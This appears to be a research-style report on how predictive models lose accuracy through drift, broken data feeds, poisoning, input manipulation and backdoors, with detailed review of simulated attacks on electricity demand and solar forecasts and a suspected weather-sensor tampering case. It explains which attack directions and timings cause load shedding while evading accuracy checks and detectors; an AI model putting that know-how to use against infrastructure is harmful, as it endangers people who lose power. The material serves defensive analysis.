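# Loss of accuracy in AI predictions as a security harm in power grids, finance and medicine

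## How predictions lose accuracy, and when that is a security harm

A predictive model is a program that estimates an unknown quantity from known ones, after developers have fitted it to past cases in which both were recorded. Grid operators use such models to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand from the weather and the calendar. Hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of being readmitted within a month, banks to score borrowers, and property firms to estimate what a house will sell for. A person or another program then acts on the estimate.

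Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's estimates match what then happens. It is measured on data not used in training, because a model can reproduce its training cases almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Accuracy can fall because the world changes, a data feed breaks or someone tampers with the data. The resulting loss of money, electricity or health may be the same whatever the cause, so specialists disagree about what counts as a security problem.

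### Measures of accuracy

A common measure of error in forecasts of a quantity is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a share of the true value. If electricity demand is forecast at 950, 880 and 515 megawatts for three successive hours, and actual demand is 1,000, 800 and 500, the errors are 5, 10 and 3 per cent and the MAPE is 6 per cent. The first forecast was too low and the other two were too high, but the MAPE counts only the size of each error.

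Risk scores need other measures, because the outcome either happens or does not. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might give scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients who return to hospital, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who do not. Pairing each patient who returns with each who does not gives six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly and gets one wrong (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

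A hospital that acts on a score usually sets a threshold and flags everyone above it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are true cases. If 100 patients in 1,000 will develop a condition and the model flags 170 people, 80 of them correctly, its sensitivity is 80 per cent and its positive predictive value is 47 per cent. Clinicians often prefer the inverse of positive predictive value, the number needed to screen. In this example, staff must look at about two flagged patients to find one true case.

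A model is well calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 10 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent have the outcome. A crude check divides the observed number of outcomes by the expected number. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) applied it to a hospital readmission score in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. If 200 patients each have a predicted risk of 10 per cent, the expected number is 20, so 30 outcomes would give a ratio of 1.5 and mean that the scores are too low. But the ratio can be 1 even when the scores are bad. If 100 patients have a predicted risk of 5 per cent, another 100 have a predicted risk of 25 per cent, and 15 in each group have the outcome, the expected and observed totals are both 30. Yet the model has badly underestimated the first group's risk and badly overestimated the second's.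 Davis and colleagues warn that their check may hide errors within the ranges of risk that matter to doctors.

All these measures require the true outcome, which is known only after a delay. Nobody can check a 30-day readmission score until the 30 days are over, and a mortgage default may take years to occur. In the meantime, the operator acts on predictions of unknown accuracy.

### Drift and broken data feeds

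Drift is a loss of accuracy over time that happens without an attacker, because the data or the relationships within them have changed since training. A model learns from the joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y, written P(X, Y), and different parts of that distribution can change.

The distribution of inputs, P(X), may change. For example, a demand model fitted to mild summers may be used to forecast a week hotter than any in its records. Even if people respond to heat as they always did, the model must extrapolate because its data include no temperatures that high.

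The outcome can also become more or less frequent, which is a change in P(Y). In the example above, the model caught 80 per cent of true cases and raised a false alarm for 10 per cent of everyone else. With the same two rates, in a group of 1,000 people of whom only 10 will fall ill, the model finds 8 true cases and raises 99 false alarms, so its positive predictive value drops from 47 per cent to about 7 per cent. Its sensitivity has not changed and its AUC need not change either, but the tool is now much worse for the clinic that has to answer the alarms.

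At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Davis and colleagues tracked a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. During its first year, the median number needed to screen was 19. It jumped in February 2021, and the median afterwards was 136. The hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader population; within the original population, the figure was still 22. Suicidal thoughts and attempts were probably much rarer in the broader population, though a different mix of people may also have contributed.

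The relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), can also change, which is usually called concept drift. For example, when households install solar panels, they draw less power from the grid on a sunny noon than they used to in the same weather. A forecast based on the old relation will then be wrong, even though the temperature reading is accurate and the sunshine is within its normal range. Checking the inputs alone won't reveal this change, so it has to be detected from actual demand.

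A change in a model's measured calibration can have more than one explanation. The readmission score at Vanderbilt held steady for two and a half years, after which the ratio of observed to expected readmissions seemed to fall. Davis and colleagues point out that the model could have been losing calibration, or the hospital could have been getting better at preventing readmissions.

Broken data feeds should be treated separately from drift, although official guidance tends to group them together. *AI Data Security*, a joint information sheet issued in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, defines drift as change in the statistical properties of the inputs. One of its examples is a field that switches from miles to kilometres. A 100-mile journey is then recorded as 161, and the model treats it as a longer journey.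 Because only the units have changed, an engineer can repair the conversion, whereas true drift calls for recalibrating or retraining the model. The sheet's other examples are a new kind of malware that an anti-virus model has not encountered before, and a company merger that produces unfamiliar patterns of access to data, which a security model may mistake for an intrusion. The merger changes the relation between inputs and their meaning, so the sheet's examples go beyond its definition.

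### Poisoned training data and manipulated inputs

The usual reference for deliberate attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The research organisation MITRE keeps a parallel catalogue, ATLAS, of techniques that adversaries use or could use against AI systems.

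In data poisoning, an attacker who controls part of the training data inserts or alters records. Some attackers can also change the labels (the recorded outcomes). NIST dates the first known poisoning attack, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. The effect of an attack depends on the attacker's aim.

- In availability poisoning the attacker degrades the model on all cases, until it is of no use. An early example filled training spam with words from legitimate mail, so that the finished filter blocked honest messages.
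- In targeted poisoning the attacker wants a wrong answer on a few chosen cases. A variant covers a whole subpopulation, such as everyone who shares certain features.
- A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen signal is present in the input. The attacker therefore needs some control over the data at both stages.

MITRE's ATLAS entries divide these attacks differently. *Poison Training Data* describes altering data or labels to embed a hard-to-detect weakness for later use, which is closest to the backdoor. A separate entry, *Erode Dataset Integrity*, covers spoiling a dataset so that people trust it less and waste resources correcting it. An attacker with access to the finished model can instead change its weights directly. *Poison AI Model* covers this, whether the change affects only targeted categories or reduces performance generally.

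In input manipulation, the attacker alters the data that a trained model receives when it makes a prediction. NIST calls this evasion, and MITRE uses a similar term, *Evade AI Model*. Both terms come from classification, where the attacker wants malware to be classified as harmless or one person's face to be mistaken for another's. A demand forecast is a number rather than a category, and the attacker pushes it up or down. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes this case more closely. In that technique, adversarial inputs degrade the model's performance over time, until the victim loses confidence in the system and spends time and money fixing it or doing its work by hand.

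In ordinary security usage, "integrity" means that nobody has changed data or models without authority, so people can trust them. NIST instead uses the term to classify attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack that forces a model to make chosen wrong predictions is an integrity violation, while one that ruins its predictions across the board is an availability attack, though both violate integrity in the ordinary sense.

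These attacks happen outside laboratories less often than the size of the literature suggests. NIST says that many of the evasion attacks it describes exist only as research demonstrations. The real cases it describes are often crude. Among 4,600 images about which a commercial phishing detector was uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred the pictures instead of computing an optimal disturbance. Many experiments also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attack), which is a sensible way to test the worst case but gives little indication of how often it occurs.

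An attack on a few chosen cases can be hard to detect from average accuracy. For example, a bank's model that classifies 10,000 loan applications with 95 per cent accuracy gets 500 wrong. If an attacker obtains 20 loans by making the model approve applications it would otherwise have correctly rejected, accuracy falls to 94.8 per cent. Chance alone moves the figure by about 0.2 points between batches of that size, so the drop would give someone watching only the average no reason to investigate.

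NIST makes the same distinction. Availability poisoning usually does enough damage to show up in standard measures such as the AUC, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against, and researchers have proved an impossibility result for defences against subpopulation attacks. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, adds that testing a model on clean data gives no protection, because a well-designed attack keeps accuracy on that data high and the model passes. The evidence is limited, however, because with one exception the targeted attacks that NIST reviews had been tried only on images. The subpopulation variant also covers tabular data, the kind that banks and hospitals hold.

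Drift can go unnoticed in the same way, as the example of the two miscalibrated groups of patients showed. A model may get worse for one group while its overall score stays the same. In an attack, however, the attacker chooses the group based on how much they gain from the error.

### From a wrong prediction to a loss

An inaccurate prediction causes harm only when a decision rule uses it to produce an action with worse results than the right action would have had. If a hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is above 20 per cent, a patient whose score falls from 30 to 25 is still flagged. A patient whose score falls from 21 to 19 is not, though a nurse may notice that patient anyway. An experiment that reports a higher mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) therefore shows only that the predictions became less accurate. Whether the errors changed decisions and caused harm needs separate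 evidence.

The damage from a prediction is the expected cost of acting on it, minus the cost of acting on the truth:

D = E[C(a(p), y)] − E[C(a(y), y)]

Here p is the prediction, y is what happens, a(·) is the action the decision rule picks, C is the cost of that action given the outcome, and E is the average over all cases. No forecast is perfect, so D is above zero even without an attack or drift. The harm from either is the increase in D that it causes.

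Forecasts that are too high and too low by the same amount rarely cost the same. Suppose a utility buys power a day ahead at $50 per megawatt-hour, covers any shortfall at the last minute at $550, and resells any surplus at $30. Demand in a certain hour turns out to be 1,000 megawatt-hours. A forecast 5 per cent too low, at 950, leaves the utility to buy the missing 50 at an extra $500 each, for a total of $25,000. A forecast 5 per cent too high, at 1,050, leaves it with 50 to resell at a loss of $20 each, for a total of $1,000.

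| Pattern of error, with demand always 1,000 | MAPE | Average damage per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too high and 5% too low, equally often | 5% | $13,000 |
| Always 5% too high | 5% | $1,000 |
| Always 5% too low | 5% | $25,000 |

An attacker who turned the first pattern into the third would nearly double the damage without changing the MAPE. Drift in the same direction would have the same effect. Anyone who monitors only the size of the error will miss both.

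A utility that knows what forecast errors cost can protect itself by buying extra power. If each unit short costs $500 and each unit over costs $20, the cheapest policy is to buy enough to cover demand about 96% of the time (500 divided by 520), which is well above the middle of the forecast. That margin absorbs ordinary errors. But the utility sizes it from the model's past record, and an attack or a sharp change in the world produces errors that the record does not contain. When a shortage exceeds the margin, the harm can increase sharply. If nobody has power to sell at the last minute, the operator has to cut off some customers to keep supply and demand in balance (load shedding), which harms people who never saw the forecast.

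The same arithmetic applies to a threshold in medicine. If a missed case costs $4,900 and a false alarm costs $100, flagging a patient is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 2 per cent (100 divided by 5,000). If the scores then lose their calibration and each falls to a third of the true risk, the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same, but patients with a true risk between 2 and 6 per cent are no longer flagged. For a patient at 5 per cent, the expected cost rises from $95 (a 95 per cent chance of a false alarm) to $245 (a 5 per cent chance of a missed case). A hospital that tracked only the AUC would not detect the problem.

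### Security or reliability

The loss in each of these sums is the same whether or not an attacker caused it. Official documents differ on whether it is a security harm in both cases.

In their joint sheet, NSA and the partner agencies name drift as one of three significant areas of data security risk, alongside the data supply chain and maliciously modified data. They call drift natural and expected, but warn that small losses of performance can grow into large losses of accuracy and integrity that are hard to correct. Oddly, the definition of data security that the sheet borrows from the US intelligence community does not cover drift. It refers to protecting data from "unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction", and drift caused by a hot summer involves no unauthorised act. The sheet's definition of data integrity is broader. It covers unexpected changes to data,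 such as the switch from miles to kilometres, whether or not anybody meant harm.

On the strict view, a failure is a security problem only if an adversary is involved, and otherwise it is a reliability problem. The taxonomies imply this boundary without arguing for it. NIST acknowledges that design flaws can make a system inaccurate without an attacker, but leaves such failures out of scope. The ATLAS definitions quoted above all concern what adversaries do. However, NIST has not applied the boundary consistently. Its slide set *Cyber AI Profile* lists model drift and inaccurate results among the challenges in protecting an organisation's AI, in the same column as adversarial attacks. The draft that came out of that project, *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), is limited to cybersecurity, but its introduction mentions AI that makes mistakes together with AI that attackers manipulate.

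The best argument for the strict view is that an adversary, unlike the weather, can study a utility's safety margin and aim just beyond it. Engineers can estimate ordinary drift from past years and allow for it, but the past frequency of attacks is a weak guide to what an attacker will do after the defences change. An attacker can also put a small error where a missed case is very harmful without moving the average, so a given loss of measured accuracy may do far more damage when somebody has planned it. In practice, a crime also calls for evidence, a report and a suspect, unlike a hot summer, and security staff would be overwhelmed if every forecasting miss counted as a security incident.

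When a forecast misses, the control room operator has to act before anyone knows the cause. NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong about both. A change of units, which the NSA sheet itself lists as a cause of drift, is abrupt. The jump at Vanderbilt was also abrupt, and it happened because the hospital had widened the use of its model. An attacker can work slowly, as MITRE's phrase about eroding confidence "over time" suggests, and a targeted attack may produce no visible change.

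Base rates weaken the rule further. Suppose that every attack caused a sudden fall in accuracy, and that broken feeds and other innocent events caused twenty such falls for each one that an attacker caused. On average, one sudden fall in 21 would then be an attack. The figure of twenty is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable count, but wherever innocent faults are much more common than attacks, most alarming changes will be innocent. Operators still have to find the ones that attackers caused.

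Correcting for drift can also expose a model to attack. NIST describes models that monitor industrial plants for signs of intrusion. Because the plant's signals drift in normal use, operators regularly retrain these models on recent data. An attacker who can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining causes the model to classify them as normal, so the real attack later goes unnoticed. If the reliability team handled only drift and the security team handled only poisoning, neither would cover this case.

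In practice the two views lead to overlapping measures. NIST's (2026) draft outline of security controls for organisations that use predictive AI starts from the strict view, deriving the controls from NIST's list of attacks. But the candidate controls include continuous monitoring and fail-safe procedures, which would help just as much against a broken data feed.

The wide view seems right until the cause is known, and the strict view after that. Mistaking poisoned data for drift is worse than mistaking a faulty unit conversion for an attack, because it leads to retraining the model on the poisoned data, whereas the other mistake wastes a few days of an investigator's time. Once the cause is known, most of the remaining questions depend on whether there was an adversary, including whether to expect another attempt, whether other data from the same source are usable, and whether the police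 should be involved.

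## Falsified temperature data in electricity demand forecasts

Electricity demand depends strongly on temperature, and demand forecasts mostly use temperature data from outside weather services. An attacker who altered this data on its way to a grid operator could make the forecast wrong without accessing the operator's computers. This is input manipulation, because the forecasting model itself is unchanged. Whether anyone would lose power depends on how the operator uses the forecast.

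### Unit commitment and economic dispatch

A large power station can take hours to start, so the operator has to decide the day before which generators to have running. Engineers call this decision unit commitment. A program searches for the cheapest schedule whose output matches forecast demand in every hour of the next day:

minimise R(q) + S(u), with Σ q(g, t) = F(t) for every hour t

Here q(g, t) is the output of generator g in hour t, u records which generators are on, R is the running cost, S is the cost of starting and stopping, and F(t) is the forecast. The schedule must also respect each generator's physical limits, which are a minimum and maximum output, a ramp limit (the most its output can change in an hour) and a minimum time it must stay on or off after a switch. Operators also require spare capacity on running generators, called spinning reserve, to cover surprises.

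On the day itself, the operator sets the output of the running generators to meet real demand, L(t), as cheaply as possible. This second step is economic dispatch:

minimise R(q), with Σ q(g, t) = L(t), counting only generators that are on

The forecast no longer appears in this problem, but it has already determined which generators the operator can use. If those generators cannot reach L(t) even at full output, the problem has no solution and the operator has to shed load.

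### A simulated attack on Swiss demand forecasts

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, ran both steps on falsified forecasts. They used real hourly demand data for Switzerland from January 2015 to May 2017, mostly between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts (MW), and day-ahead weather forecasts for Zurich, Basel, Lucerne and other cities. Their hypothetical grid has seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW, a spinning reserve of 3 per cent of forecast demand and no network limits, so power from any generator can reach any customer.

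They trained three neural networks on 80 per cent of the data and kept the rest for testing. The first was a feed-forward network, which takes in all the recent hours at once. The second was a recurrent network, which processes the hours in order. The third was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network built to retain information for longer.

In this experiment, the attacker can change only the temperatures, each by no more than a fixed amount. The attacker knows what type of network the operator uses but not its parameters, and knows nothing about the generators. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In one, the attacker trains a substitute model on a copy of the historical data to find out which changes matter. In the other, the attacker has no such data but can submit inputs to the operator's model and see its forecasts. Chen and colleagues consider this possible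 where a utility buys forecasting as an online service. With a limit of 4°F (2.2°C) on each change, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) rose as follows.

| Forecasting model | True temperatures | Attacker with historical data | Attacker who can query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

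These errors are surprisingly large for such a small change in temperature. Even with a limit of 1°F (about half a degree Celsius), the recurrent network's forecast moved by more than 500 MW in some hours, at least 5 per cent of Swiss demand. Real demand would probably not change that much, so the more likely explanation is that the networks are too sensitive to particular temperature patterns, which the attacker looks for. Ordinary weather errors do not seem to have this effect, since the clean test also used day-ahead weather forecasts and the MAPE stayed below 1.7 per cent. A test with random shifts of 4°F would have separated the two explanations better, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

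Researchers simulated ten weeks of grid operation using demand forecasts that falsified temperature data had pushed too low. Load shedding occurred on 27 per cent of days (19 out of 70) when the attacker had historical data and on 31 per cent (22 days) when the attacker could query the model. On one of these days, the operator kept a 1,500 MW generator switched off that it would have run under a correct forecast, and midday demand then exceeded the falsified forecast by more than 1,000 MW.

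Ramp violations, in which the running generators could not increase their output as fast as demand rose, were far more common, occurring on 90 and 86 per cent of days. In one example, the falsified forecast showed a steep early-morning rise in demand as more gradual, so the operator scheduled too little fast-ramping capacity.

Both results are counts of days. Chen and colleagues do not report how much load the operator shed or for how long, so a day with a brief, small shortage counts the same as a day with a serious one. They also do not report how often ramp violations happened with the true temperatures, so readers cannot tell how many violations the attack caused.

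A separate test measured costs when an attacker with historical data pushed the forecasts up over three randomly chosen weeks. Small shifts added little cost, mostly from starting extra generators. Larger shifts sometimes led to an entirely different schedule, and on some days the added cost was four to five times the system's normal hourly running cost of about $72,000. If that is the total for a day, it comes to between $290,000 and $360,000, or roughly a fifth of the normal daily cost of $1.7 million.

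### Why low forecasts do more harm than high ones

Suppose actual demand in a certain hour is 9,000 MW. A forecast 1.6 per cent too low, about the normal error, is 8,856 MW. Adding a 3 per cent reserve brings capacity to 9,122 MW, which is enough. A forecast 10 per cent too low is 8,100 MW, and the same reserve brings capacity to only 8,343 MW, 657 MW short of demand.

A reserve equal to a share r of the forecast covers an underestimate of up to r/(1 + r) of real demand. A 3 per cent reserve therefore covers an error of up to 2.9 per cent. To cover a 10 per cent error, the operator would need a reserve of about 11 per cent.

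Real generators come in large units, however, so an operator cannot commit exactly 8,343 MW. If the 11,900 MW came from seven identical units of 1,700 MW, an operator using the falsified forecast would commit five units, or 8,500 MW, and the shortage would be 500 MW. With the normal forecast, the operator would commit six units, or 10,200 MW. A forecast 8 per cent too low would require 8,528 MW and therefore the sixth unit, so nobody would lose power. In this example the attack causes no shortage until the error reaches about 8.3 per cent, when the shortage jumps to 500 MW. This may help explain why errors averaging around 10 per cent led to load shedding on fewer than a third of the days.

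If the forecast is 10 per cent too high, at 9,900 MW, the operator needs 10,197 MW including the reserve, which the same six units can supply. At other levels of demand, the same error might lead the operator to start a seventh. The operator would then pay to start an unneeded generator and run the others less efficiently, but every customer would still have power. A high forecast could cause a physical failure only if so many generators were running that their combined minimum output exceeded demand.

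In the Swiss simulation, attacks that lowered the forecast tended to produce larger errors than those that raised it, so the forecast was easier to push in the more harmful direction.

### How far the result applies to a working grid

The frequency of load shedding depends heavily on the invented grid, and not all of its simplifications favour the attacker. Leaving out network limits makes the operator's job easier, because real lines may be unable to carry a generator's spare capacity to the customers who need it. Chen and colleagues expected more severe effects in a grid with more constraints.

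The thin reserve, by contrast, makes the simulated attack more damaging. At a forecast of 9,000 MW, a 3 per cent reserve is 270 MW, less than a fifth of the output of the 1,500 MW generator in the simulated fleet. If that generator broke down at full output, the operator might have to shed load even without an attack. An operator who kept 1,500 MW in reserve for such a breakdown would have 9,600 MW available after a forecast of 8,100 MW, enough to meet real demand of 9,000 MW. But the attack would have used up 900 MW of the reserve, and the remaining 600 MW would not be enough to replace the generator if it then failed.

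The simulation also leaves out two ways a real operator could respond to a low forecast. Total capacity is 11,900 MW, well above the highest demand, so any shortage in the simulation occurs because too few generators are running. A real operator who saw demand rising above the forecast during the morning could start some fast-starting generators or buy power from neighbouring countries. How much this would help depends on how many such generators there are and whether the neighbours have spare power, which they may not if the same cold weather has reached them. Forecasts that are too low can also cause trouble without an attacker, as they did in Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

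Comparing several forecasts helps only if they do not all rely on the falsified data. Temperatures that misled the attacker's substitute model also misled the operator's model, so a second neural network using the same weather feed could be wrong in the same direction. A forecast based on another weather service, or even a crude estimate from last week's demand, would be a better check. When demand is 9,000 MW, a forecast 10 per cent too low is off by 900 MW, about six times the normal error of 144 MW, and an operator comparing forecasts should be able to notice the difference. Chen and colleagues argue that the attack could escape notice because plots of the true and false temperatures look similar, but they did not run a detector on the temperatures or test the defences they recommend, anomaly detection and robust statistics.

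The experiment also assumes that the attacker can already alter the weather feed, so it gives no evidence of how hard that would be. In the version with historical data, the attacker trained the substitute model on the same dataset the operator used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack.

The large forecast errors are therefore the better-supported result, at least for these networks. The rates of 27 and 31 per cent apply to a grid with little reserve, no imports and no chance to revise the schedule, and most real operators would probably do better.

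### Falsified local forecasts on a network

*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), by the same group, includes the network, which the earlier work left out. It uses two standard test grids published by the engineering association IEEE, one with 14 buses and the other with 118. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Each area has its own demand forecast, and the attacker can falsify the temperatures behind some of these forecasts. Both grids have more than one and a half times the capacity needed for the yearly peak, but the reserve is again 3 per cent.

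No load shedding occurred with clean forecasts. On the 14-bus grid, an attacker who knew the network's layout and limits and could shift temperatures by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying a single local forecast was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker who did not know the network and picked areas at random also caused load shedding, but generally had to falsify more forecasts.

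These figures are easier to interpret than those of the first study because no load is shed without the attack, so all of the shedding must come from it. The result also confirms that a large stock of generators gives little protection if too few of them are on. The other objections remain, because the operator still has a small reserve and cannot correct the schedule later. The attacker also knows the limits of every line and generator, and so is much better informed than the one in the first study.

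The paper gives only one example day for the 118-bus grid. With five or ten local forecasts falsified, the operator switched off several generators that a correct forecast would have kept on. Some lines were then overloaded and some customers lost power. The example shows that falsifying a few local forecasts can disturb a larger network, but not how often this would happen.

### Restoring power after an outage

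A grid has very little room for error just after a blackout. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates the recovery of a local network with 123 buses. Faults divide the network into four microgrids, each restarted by its own generators. The operator reconnects customers in stages, following a plan based on forecasts of their demand.

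Those forecasts have to allow for a surge, because heaters, refrigerators and other appliances all start together when power returns. The model describes the load at time t after reconnection as

P(t) = P₀ × (1 + a·e^(−t/τ))

where P₀ is normal demand, a is the size of the surge and τ determines how quickly it fades. For homes in the morning, a is 1.33 and τ is 11.5 minutes. Their load therefore starts at 2.33 times normal, and after 11.5 minutes it is still about one and a half times normal.

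The attacker falsifies weather data behind the forecasts for seven buses, changing only the few entries to which the forecast is most sensitive. Chao and colleagues made a restoration plan from the falsified forecasts and then checked whether the plan would work on the network under real demand. The first microgrid recovered fully. In the second, changes to six weather entries left 22 per cent of the load unrestored, and in the third, changes to eight left 1 per cent. Restoration of the fourth failed at its second stage after changes to four entries, leaving about 81 per cent of the load unrestored.

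Small forecast errors caused these failures. In the fourth microgrid, the falsified forecast for the second stage was 2,822 kilowatts and the real load was 2,844, a difference of 22 kilowatts, or 0.8 per cent. A difference of 21 kilowatts at the first stage had done no harm. Most generators in the model deliver a fixed output set by the plan, so the few that control voltage and frequency have to make up any difference between the forecast and the real load. At the first stage, only their maximum output limits them. From the second stage on, they are also limited in how quickly they can change their output, and they could not supply the extra 22 kilowatts.

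A forecast error of 0.8 per cent is about half the normal error in the Swiss study, and forecasts for a small area are usually less accurate than those for a whole country. Chao and colleagues assume that forecasts are accurate unless someone attacks them. If the assumption is wrong, a plan this fragile would often fail without an attack. Their results are therefore better evidence of the plan's lack of spare capacity than of the added danger from an attack. Chao and colleagues suggest letting the fixed-output generators supply more of the load in the early stages so that the flexible ones keep some capacity free, which would help against both ordinary forecast errors and those caused by an attack.

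The 81 per cent refers to the network being unable to carry out the plan as written, not to how long people would be without power. The study does not model an operator who notices the failure and makes a new plan.

### Electricity prices and industrial demand

In industrial demand response, a factory that can store some of its product runs harder when electricity is cheap and slows down when it is expensive, so it needs a forecast of the next day's prices. An attacker who falsified the data behind that forecast could make the factory buy electricity at the wrong hours, though it would still get its power.

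The size of the forecast error is a poor measure of the financial loss here. Suppose the true prices in four hours are €40, €60, €80 and €100 per megawatt-hour, and a plant's operator must buy one megawatt-hour in each of any two of them. With a correct forecast, the operator chooses the first two hours and pays €100. If an attacker raises every forecast price by €50, the average error is €50, but the operator still chooses the first two hours and pays €100. If the attacker instead reverses the forecast to €100, €80, €60 and €40, the average error is only €40, but the operator chooses the last two hours and pays €180.

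Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, found the same pattern in simulations of the German day-ahead market. They trained a neural network to predict prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar output and from the previous day's prices, and tested it on November 2024. One attack moved the price forecast as far as possible from its original value. The other tried to mirror the day's prices around their average, as in the example. The first attack produced forecast errors two to three times as large as the second, but the second cost the plants more.

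They also asked how much an attacker could do without being noticed. From plots of the altered inputs, they judged that a person might overlook changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much each input normally varies). The table shows their results for the mirroring attack on four electrolysis processes over the month. The last column is for changes five times as large, which they consider easy to see.

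| Process | Saving from demand response | Extra cost, change hard to notice | Extra cost, change easy to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

The hard-to-notice changes cost each plant between 4 and 7 per cent of its saving. Only the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run at a constant rate, and only under the larger changes. The attacker in these tests knew the forecasting model completely, which should make the attack stronger than a realistic one. But Kortmann and Cramer point out that mirroring is a simple method, and that an attack designed around a plant's own constraints might cost the plant more. In summer, solar power gives the day's prices a shape that was hard to reverse with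 this attack, and demand response kept its benefits even under the largest changes.

These losses are much less alarming than load shedding, partly because a plant that buys at slightly worse hours pays only slightly more, whereas a grid that is one generator short may have to disconnect customers drawing hundreds of megawatts.

### Backdoors in forecasts for local networks

The attacks described so far do not change the model. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the Swiss study, describes a backdoor planted in models that mainly forecast local generation such as solar power. The attacker later triggers a harmful forecast by inserting a certain pattern into the recent measurements in the live data.

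They tested the backdoor on four standard networks of 13 to 123 buses, with three operating tasks: controlling voltage and reducing power losses; scheduling batteries and power purchases at the lowest cost; and combining both with electric vehicle charging. For each task, they used the forecast to make a schedule, applied it to actual conditions and compared the result with the best possible schedule. The table gives averages over the four networks.

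| Task | Gap to the best schedule, clean model | Gap, backdoor active | Voltage violations, clean model | Voltage violations, backdoor active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Batteries and purchases | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Combined, with vehicle charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

Voltage violations, defined here as departures of more than 5 per cent from the nominal voltage, became roughly three to six times as common but remained below 1 per cent on average. So in most of the tests, the main effect was a much worse schedule.

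In one example from the combined task, the backdoored model predicted too much solar power, so the operator expected to need less power from elsewhere, as it would after a low demand forecast. The batteries did not charge enough in advance, and in the evening the network had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt vehicle charging. When Chen and colleagues removed the operator's ability to restrict charging, which was its last means of reducing demand, the program could find no workable schedule.

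The backdoor was hard to find with standard tests. On clean data from the 33-bus network, the backdoored model had a mean squared error of 0.050, against 0.046 for a model without a backdoor. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data scored an AUC of about 0.50 on the poisoned data, no better than guessing. Against three older attacks, they scored from 0.52 to 0.82. But the attack's designers chose these tests, and a detector built to find this backdoor might do better.

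The attacker also needs more access than in the Swiss study. He has to influence the training data, get the trigger into the live measurements, and observe both the forecasts and the operating decisions based on them. This would be much harder than altering a weather feed for most outsiders, but perhaps not for a company that supplies the forecasting model and also handles its data.

Like Kortmann and Cramer, this group found that the most damaging attack was not the one with the largest forecast error. The group's backdoor moved the forecast less than an earlier one but did more harm, because they chose the hours and direction of the error according to how the operator would act on the forecast.

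### Real tampering with temperature data

All of these studies are simulations, and none cites a real case of someone falsifying temperatures to mislead a demand forecast. The absence of a cited case is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a forecast that is too low looks like an ordinary error unless someone has saved the temperatures the model received and can compare them with those the weather service sent.

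However, someone may have tampered with temperature data in France to win bets. In April 2026 the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint about its automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the recorded temperature rose unexpectedly by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. The betting site Polymarket used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris, and bets on those two days came to about $1.4 million.

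*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that one Polymarket user won $14,000 on the first day and another won $20,000 on the second. Members of a French climate association speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer on the sensor, but nobody had confirmed the cause at the time of the report.

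If the suspicion is right, someone changed a temperature reading that other people relied on, and needed no knowledge of machine learning to do it. But this was a measurement at one station, whereas the Swiss attack alters forecasts for several cities. A false reading would have to pass through a weather model before it could affect such forecasts, which would be a different kind of attack.

The change was also crude. On 15 April the temperature rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply. Traders and independent meteorologists noticed because the readings were public and money depended on them. A 2°C shift in a commercial weather feed would be less than half as large, and probably only the supplier and its customer could notice it.

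## Demand forecasts in Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

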